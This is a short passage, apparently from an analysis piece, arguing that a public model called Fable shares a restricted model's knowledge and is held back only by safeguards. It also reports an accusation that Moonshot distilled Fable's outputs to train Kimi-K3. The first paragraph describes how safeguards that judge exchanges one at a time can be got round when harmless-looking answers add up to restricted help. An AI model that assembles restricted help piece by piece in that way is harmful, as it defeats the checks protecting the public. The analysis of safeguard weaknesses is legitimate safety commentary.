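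Fable, the public version, needs a different kind of trust because it has the same underlying knowledge as Mythos and only its safeguards hold it back. It is not a safe model in the sense used in the copyright work of Vyas and colleagues, where the safe model had never seen the protected material. If Fable's safeguards judge exchanges one at a time, harmless-looking answers can still add up to something a vetted user would have received directly.

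Safeguards on cybersecurity and biology also do not cover the skills that distillers have mostly sought. NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Moonshot of training its Kimi-K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, an earlier public model in the same line. The skills Moonshot wanted included coding and mathematics, which Anthropic sells to everyone.
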